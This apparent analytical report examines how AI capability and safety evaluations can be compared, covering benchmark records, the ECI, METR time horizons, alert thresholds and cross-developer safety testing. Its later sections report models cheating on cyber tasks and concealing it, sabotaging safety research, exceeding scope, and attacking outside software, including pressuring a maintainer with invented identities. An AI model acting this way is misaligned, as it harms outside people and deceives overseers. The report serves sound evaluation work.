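For nearly every pair of model and benchmark, an overseer has no second result to check against the first. However, developers don't report most of the results themselves. For example, 186 of GPT-5's 213 results came from third parties. Results that only the developer had reported were most common on benchmarks for agents, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

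The low figure for safety is encouraging, but the true share of safety results that nobody outside the company has checked could be much higher. Companies describe many tests of dangerous capabilities only in their system cards, and the audit counts these tests only if someone adds them to the database.

#### Conflicting scores

The finding that 51.9% of groups diverge is based on only 181 groups, of which 94 diverged. Of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with results from more than one party, only 7.2% diverged. The rates probably differ because organisations often report different metrics for the same benchmark, so their results cannot be compared. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and only six had scores that diverged beyond the threshold.

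Some of the divergence may not be real. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so on a test with 30 questions, a change in two answers exceeds it. Software also has to decide which names refer to the same model, metric or benchmark. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type by hand, the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They acknowledge that merging two different benchmarks would create false conflicts and splitting one benchmark in two would hide real ones.

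One of their examples may be a false conflict. They report that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and they don't say which size was tested, so the two scores could easily belong to different models. Stable identifiers from a registry would settle such cases. Until then, a conflict between two scores is weak evidence that either tester made a mistake, though it is a good reason to check the underlying records.

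#### Missing descriptions

The median completeness of 10.7% equals three fields out of 28. It is low mostly because Evaluation Cards takes its benchmark descriptions from a tool that writes them automatically from papers and datasets, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and those without scored 11%. The median therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks the tool has covered, and is a poor measure of how well the benchmarks' creators documented their work.

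A high score can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing. A fully documented benchmark can still contain wrong answers or measure the wrong skill.

### Releasing individual questions and answers

To find wrong answers in a benchmark, researchers need its item-level data: each question, the conditions of the test, the model's response and the mark. An average would not have revealed that Pythia scored zero because of a line break. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such data by default. Testers already produce it in every run but usually discard it after calculating the average.

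The paper compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro. The newer models generally scored higher, although MMLU-Pro is the harder test. They may be more capable, or they may have seen the questions during training. Average scores can't show which explanation is right, but individual answers sometimes can. For example, if several models repeat a mistake from the official answer key, they have probably seen the key.

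To show that sharing this data is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Its common format keeps the original question separate from the version the harness gave the model. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Eleven models may be enough to expose an obviously broken question, but they are too few to judge reliably whether a question separates strong models from weak ones.

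Publishing questions can also ruin a test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may learn the answers and then score higher than its ability warrants. Researchers call this contamination. The OpenEval paper considers the problem manageable and asks for release only where it is legal and ethical. It also proposes a shared history of how testers have used each question and whether it has leaked. People could use this history to see which scores to distrust, but it wouldn't make a leaked question usable again. Evaluation Cards records contamination only in free text, so it doesn't yet help much, but Reuel and colleagues plan to add a proper field.

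The risk depends on whether the questions are public. If they are, the main damage is already done, but publishing the models' responses, which may include worked solutions, adds some risk. For a private test, the tester could publish the marks and withhold the questions. Every Eval Ever already gives each question a hash, computed from the question and its correct answer. Batzner and colleagues used these hashes to find that the two runs of the product-matching test had no questions in common.

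A public file of hashes and marks would let outsiders recalculate the average and compare two models question by question, without seeing the questions. They still couldn't spot a badly written question, so the tester would have to show the full set to an independent reviewer. The tester could also publish the questions once it stops using the test. This arrangement seems a better default for new benchmarks than full release or complete secrecy.

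Tests of dangerous capabilities need stricter limits on what is published. Questions about making a pathogen or attacking a power grid may be hazardous, and a model's correct answers are more so. Nobody should publish either. Most of the record could still be public, including who ran the test, which configuration they tested, and the harness and settings they used. The score often can be too, as Anthropic's system cards show, unless it would help an attacker choose a model. Every Eval Ever accepts results from private datasets, so its format doesn't require anyone to reveal the questions.

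Government testers would need the full answers as well, in a restricted database that uses the same format for every developer. They wouldn't have to build all of it from scratch, because Reuel and colleagues have published their code and other organisations can run their own copies of Evaluation Cards.

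## Putting capabilities on one scale

Even with complete records, an overseer could not rank models that were given different tests. Developers choose their own benchmarks, and testers drop old ones once most models score close to 100%. Two organisations have built scales that allow such comparisons. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which it calls a time horizon.

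### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Exam boards face the same problem when students sit papers of unequal difficulty. They use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the students' ability and the papers' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple version to AI models, and Epoch AI uses this approach in its index. The formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

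expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 0.5, and the expected score approaches 1 as capability rises further. The slope, α, sets how quickly it does.

Nobody can measure C, D or α directly, so a program searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

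This method puts models on one scale even if they took different sets of tests. Suppose model A takes two tests, model B takes only the second, and both tests have a slope of 1. Then ln(score / (1 − score)), which reverses the formula, gives the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty.

| Result | Gap (C − D) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 0.88 on test 1 | 2 | A is two units above test 1's difficulty |
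| A scores 0.27 on test 2 | −1 | A is one unit below test 2's difficulty |
| B scores 0.50 on test 2 | 0 | B is level with test 2's difficulty |

B is therefore one unit above A and three units above test 1. The formula predicts that B would score σ(3), or about 0.95, on test 1. The comparison depends on A having taken both tests. If no model had taken both, we could not tell which test was harder.

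The predictions depend only on the gaps between capability and difficulty, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. A score of 150 has no meaning by itself, but a gain of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

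An ECI point is a much smaller unit than the one in the example, so the slopes are smaller too. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar strength near its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range.

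### When tests measure different skills

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Suppose that test 1 covers mathematics and test 2 covers coding, and that B is a coding specialist that would score 0.73 on test 1. The prediction of 0.95 would be much too high, but nobody could tell from the three known results, because the formula fits them perfectly. If someone then gave B the mathematics test and refitted the formula, the best fit would put B less than half a unit above A and match none of the four scores exactly. That single ranking would not show that A is better at mathematics and B at coding.

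Real models show a milder version of this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In a separate analysis that they cite, Burnham found a second dimension behind the scores, which he or she called "Claudiness", that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

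Still, the single number is useful. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% when Ho and colleagues included benchmarks with as few as 26.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions, even though the models had answered no new ones. An index with many mathematics tests will therefore favour models that are good at mathematics. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

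### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, an approach its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on each task and checks for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve, but METR measures or estimates each task's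 difficulty beforehand instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

A time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score, but also easier to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. Nor does a model with that horizon have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

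The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### Where the two scales stand

Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its capabilities index in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

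In its original paper, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

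The two scales can be checked against each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 equals 3.4 doublings, or a horizon about ten times as long. That gives 24 hours using METR's original figure for GPT-5, or about 32 hours using the three-hour figure that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from a later version of METR's chart. Both are somewhat short of a 40-hour week, but close for such a rough conversion. The agreement only modestly supports the scales, because both rely mainly on tasks that software can mark and could therefore be wrong in the same direction.

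### Saturation and faulty questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Under the formula with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 0.50. One more unit of capability raises the score to 0.73, but going from three units above the difficulty to four raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98, a difference that could easily be chance.

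Testers sometimes keep using a saturated benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive language, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use after 2024.

Combining benchmarks helps because harder tests can take over when easier ones saturate. But people have to keep writing harder tests, and few models have scored well on a new one, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates its difficulty. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model that scored above 0.9 on nearly every available test would get no ECI score.

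Faulty questions can make a benchmark look unsaturated when it isn't. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 0.95. With a slope of 1, the formula places that model three units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors put a ceiling on scores. Epoch's current method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, which reduces the effect of random errors. But a ceiling affects all strong models equally, and can only be found by checking the individual questions.

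### Too few long tasks

METR's scale becomes unreliable when a model succeeds on nearly every task. METR can estimate where a model's success rate drops to 50% only if the test includes both tasks the model completes and longer ones it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 reached this limit in February 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

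Long tasks are expensive because a skilled person has to spend days on each one. In its January release, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models should fail some of these tasks, and those failures are needed to fit the curve. But a week-long horizon still depends partly on estimates of how long people would take, and errors in those estimates would shift the whole upper end of the scale.

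### How the set-up changes the result

Changing the harness can move a model a long way on either scale, as with the LLaMA 65B scores that Batzner and colleagues describe. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the first score would put Astra half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second would put it almost seven units above.

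The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the tailored one better indicates what Astra can do for someone who uses it well. Overseers worried about misuse should pay particular attention to the higher score, because an attacker can tailor the harness too.

METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. Its June 2026 post gives horizons of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on the choices behind the calculation, and METR doesn't consider them robust. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the latest rate of growth. METR's testers choose the scaffold, the time limit and how much text a model may generate, and reviewers decide how to score runs in which the model may have cheated. A horizon is of little use for comparison if it is reported without these details.

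Selective reporting can also distort the index, because some of its scores come from developers. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to offset this. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### Benchmarks and real work

Results from real work imply much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

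In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart and the ECI greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is growing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that software can mark all of the tasks, none involve working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers the people who provided the human times too few and unrepresentative.

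METR accepts much of this criticism. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. But OpenAI's figures are also an imperfect test of the horizon, because staff choose which jobs to give the agents and may hand over harder ones as the models improve. Even so, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The criticism applies most strongly to reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job. It applies less to using the scale to compare models tested in the same way.

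### Separate scales for dangerous capabilities

An overseer usually cares less about general capability than about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the development of more powerful AI. An overall score can miss all three. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly for biology could therefore rank well below the frontier and still be the most dangerous model for helping someone make a biological weapon.

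Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and its *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to read them. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index also includes many tests that are not in the general index, and can rate a model that has no general score.

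Epoch AI assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and most of the benchmarks don't test that. Even a cyber index can therefore miss an important part of the risk.

Epoch's separate indices can't show whether one field is progressing faster than another, because Epoch rescales them all to match the general index. An overseer who wants to compare rates of progress needs repeated results on a stable set of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models on its own cyber tasks. Its May 2026 report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that recent models were above the earlier trend. The best scores on Epoch's general index have kept roughly to their trend, so an overseer who watched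 only that index could have missed the faster progress in cyber.

Biology is harder to track publicly. Epoch doesn't describe a separate index for it, and testers have good reason to keep the most relevant questions secret. A government institute could calculate a biology index from restricted results and publish only the scores. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks for most of its separate indices, but a biology index would need more, because answering questions about viruses and helping someone through laboratory work are different skills, and each would need several tests.

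AI research also involves several skills. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff gave the agents more monitoring work, the average success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. An overseer should track tasks that depend on judgement separately from coding, because a model that can choose worthwhile research questions would remove one of the main reasons AI development still needs people.

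### Alert rules

An overseer could set thresholds on these scales that trigger closer testing. AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. But *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that cyber thresholds are difficult to set and judge.

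#### Alerts based on a score

The simplest rule uses a fixed threshold. Suppose an overseer in February 2026 had wanted extra tests for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of 12 hours, which is below the threshold, but the upper limit of its interval was 66 hours. Using the upper limit would catch more of the dangerous models but also cause more false alarms, especially when a task set is nearly saturated and the intervals are wide. Since a false alarm leads only to another test, the upper limit seems the better choice.

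For cyber capability, the overseer could compare each new model with the strongest model already fully tested. If the top of the new model's interval on the cyber index is higher, the overseer would run the full tests on the new model too. This rule would produce false alarms when a developer has tuned a model to the benchmarks. It would miss a model that is unusually good at finding flaws but ordinary at exploiting them, or one that testers ran with a poor harness.

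#### Alerts based on the rate of progress

A sudden acceleration in capabilities may matter more than any single score, because it leaves less time to prepare. Ho and colleagues tested a rule that fits two straight lines to the frontier's capability scores, one before a breakpoint and one after, and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep. In simulations with moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling in pace within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

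That error rate would make most alarms false. If progress accelerated in 10 out of 100 periods and the rule caught every case, it would raise 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones.

The rule can also miss real changes. On actual data up to late 2025, it gave an estimate that progress had been 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before, just below the threshold of 2. METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 produced a similar result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that compared the central estimate with 2 would not have raised an alarm in either case. It would make more sense to request data from the company at a ratio of about 1.5 and reserve stronger measures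 for cases that other evidence supports.

METR spent 11 weeks gathering such evidence. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

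People can dispute even what a threshold means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A threshold needs a stated measure, period and error margin, or the company and its overseer can look at the same data and disagree about whether it has been crossed.

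METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had reported in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included unreleased models. An overseer that relied on public scores would have seen a weaker signal, and probably seen it later.

An alert can't work for a model that nobody has measured. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't evaluate every important model. As of its May 2026 update, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. An overseer should treat a missing score for a frontier model as an alert too, and ask the developer for access to test the model.

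## Running the same safety tests on different models

A capability score can show that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but not whether it would start one unasked or how easily a criminal could get its help. An overseer can compare several developers' models on these safety properties only if somebody tests them in the same way.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the test. The UK's AISI and OpenAI both measured how often the model broke the limits of a cybersecurity task in 2026:

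| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's routine cyber tasks | Any attempt at a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| AISI's July runs | An unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% (1 of 35 runs) | Claude Mythos 5: 20.9% (9 of 43 runs) |
| AISI's September simulation | A complete attack on software outside the task | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
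| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The last two tests rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders. All of these rates could be correct, because each depends on the test's tasks, instructions and definition of failure. But an overseer can't compare Sol's rate from one row with Claude's rate from another.

### What a safety test can measure

Some tests measure a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody asks it to misbehave. In April 2026, for example, AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would undermine AI safety research, and found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Testers usually switch off outer safeguards for such tests, including classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions and so could hide what the model would have done.

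Other tests measure how well safeguards resist deliberate attempts to bypass them. The safeguards stay on, and the result is often the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could still bypass every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. These times are comparable only if the attackers have similar skill and access. Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so if a team tests one company's model in January and another's in June, the second may look weaker than it is.

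A test can also cover a whole product, including its tools, permissions and monitoring. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. When its experts combined them with a way to hijack the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. Testing the model or the software alone would probably have missed this attack.

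The conditions that make a comparison fair depend on which of these a tester wants to measure:

| Condition | Model's tendencies | Resistance of safeguards | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off for every model | On, as customers get them | On, including monitoring |
| Tools and internet | The same for every model | The same for every model | As each developer supplies them |
| Elicitation | Same instructions and reasoning effort, with no push towards the failure | Equally skilled attackers with equal time | Same job and same attacker's goal |
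| Number of runs | Enough to detect rare failures | Several separate attempts by different attackers | Enough to cover normal use and attacks |
| Scorer | Same rules and same access to the model's reasoning | Same definition of a harmful answer | Same definition of damage |

A product test should not give every model the same tools. A developer may have made its product safer by withholding a dangerous tool, and the results should reflect that.

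### Two developers' models on the same tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters. AISI defined cheating as reaching the goal through an action that was out of scope or against the rules. A language-model monitor checked each run for cheating.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If AISI ran every model about 475 times, chance alone could easily produce the gaps between neighbouring rates, but would rarely produce one as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks how developers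 train their models matters more.

The monitor may have been more likely to catch cheating in some models than in others. It read each model's reasoning as well as its actions, but AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating. When asked, the models didn't reliably disclose what they had done. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

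#### The July runs

A week after AISI published those results, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had been working on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

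AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The 17 to 2 split exaggerates the difference between the models, because a single run can contain many actions. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions must be among Mythos 5's 43. If the models had the same underlying rate and every run were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 50 tests.

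But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Unless these faults affected both models equally, they could explain part of the gap. The July runs therefore justify testing Mythos 5 further, but they are weak evidence that it is generally less safe than Sol.

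An overseer can learn even less from them about the other five models, which together had 44 runs, an average of fewer than nine each, and no unsanctioned actions. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The test therefore measured what a model does when its instructions have a gap, which is a different safety property from obeying an explicit ban.

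### The September comparison of OpenAI's models

AISI then built a test for this behaviour that could not reach real people. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by a language model. In each, earlier attempts at a difficult cyber challenge have failed and internet access appears to be on. Most scenarios open with a summary of the earlier work, so the tested model starts deep in a long task without AISI having to run all of it.

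AISI used other language models to simulate everything the tested model could reach, including websites and the people behind them. It ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, an open-source tool for auditing model behaviour that Anthropic published in October 2025. Anthropic's Opus 5 was usually the auditor, which runs the simulation and can rewind it after a mistake. AISI ran each scenario five times with the cyber classifiers off, and had people check the automated judges.

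Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The design implies 500 runs per model, but GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of scenarios. Sol's total can't have been exactly 500 either, since 31 completed attacks would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%. Even with only 100 independent runs each, the gap between Astra and Sol would be much too large to explain by chance.

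However, the gap partly reflects skill. Some runs ended because the model couldn't get through the simulated checks for opening an account before its budget ran out. A more capable model gets further, so it can complete more attacks without being any more willing to start them. Counting the runs in which a model takes any action against an outsider would measure willingness better than counting completed attacks.

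The wording of the instructions had a very large effect. In ten scenarios where Astra had often shown the behaviour, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," it did so in 4 of 49. This drop of 44 percentage points is almost twice the gap between Astra and Sol in the main test. The ten scenarios are not typical, but two testers who worded the scope differently could still report very different rates for the same model.

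Identical conditions can affect models unequally. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Each time, the same automated message told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human operator who answered "no" might therefore have lowered Astra's rate considerably without changing Sol's.

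OpenAI reached the opposite ranking with a test it built after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The test checks whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results, although its system card described them. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files better than Sol, and takes fewer destructive actions in workplace settings. Astra may well be safer than Sol at ordinary office work but more dangerous in a long cyber task, and a single safety ranking would hide that difference.

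### Joint tests by governments

Governments have been testing models together since 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A joint exercise in 2025 tried out methods for testing agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. By July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had met in Seoul to continue work on shared good practice.

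AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Comparing how often Kimi K3 and Astra act without permission would require a test like the September simulation.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Serious failures are often rare, which makes them hard to compare with small tests. If one model fails in 2% of runs and another in 4%, a tester who runs each model 100 times should expect about two failures from the first and four from the second. In roughly a quarter of such tests, the worse model would fail no more often than the better one.

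A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally safe models to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 4%, the result is about 1,140 runs per model. The number grows quickly as failures become rarer:

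| True failure rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The formula assumes independent runs. Repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one, because a model that fails once in a scenario is likely to fail in it again. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the tester would need three times as many runs, or about 3,400. Giving both models the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision, since the tester can compare the models scenario by scenario.

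A result of zero failures also needs to be reported with the number of runs. If a model has no failures in n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 150 clean runs to show that the rate is probably below 2%, and 3,000 to show that it is probably below 0.1%.

Comparing more models also produces more false differences by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a tester who allows a 5% error rate for each pair should expect about two false differences even if all ten are equally safe.

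Long, realistic tests become too expensive at these numbers. In AISI's December 2026 test on a hardened cyber range, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 1,140 runs would cost about $190,000 for one model. For rare failures, a simulation that starts in the middle of a task, as in September, is a sensible compromise. Fewer full-length runs can then check that models behave similarly in both.

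Testers can also save money by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, gives an example with 200 questions asked ten times each. The method removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned trials, which would leave between 60 and 860. At a failure rate of 2%, 60 trials would contain only about one failure, so the savings should be much smaller in tests for rare failures. The tester also has to set the stopping rule in advance and apply it to every model, because otherwise it would be easy to stop when a favoured model happened to be ahead.

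### Models that recognise tests

More runs don't help if a model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. It might behave well because it suspects somebody is watching, which makes it look safer than it is. Or it might break a rule because it thinks the people and systems around it are fake, which could make it look more dangerous than it is.

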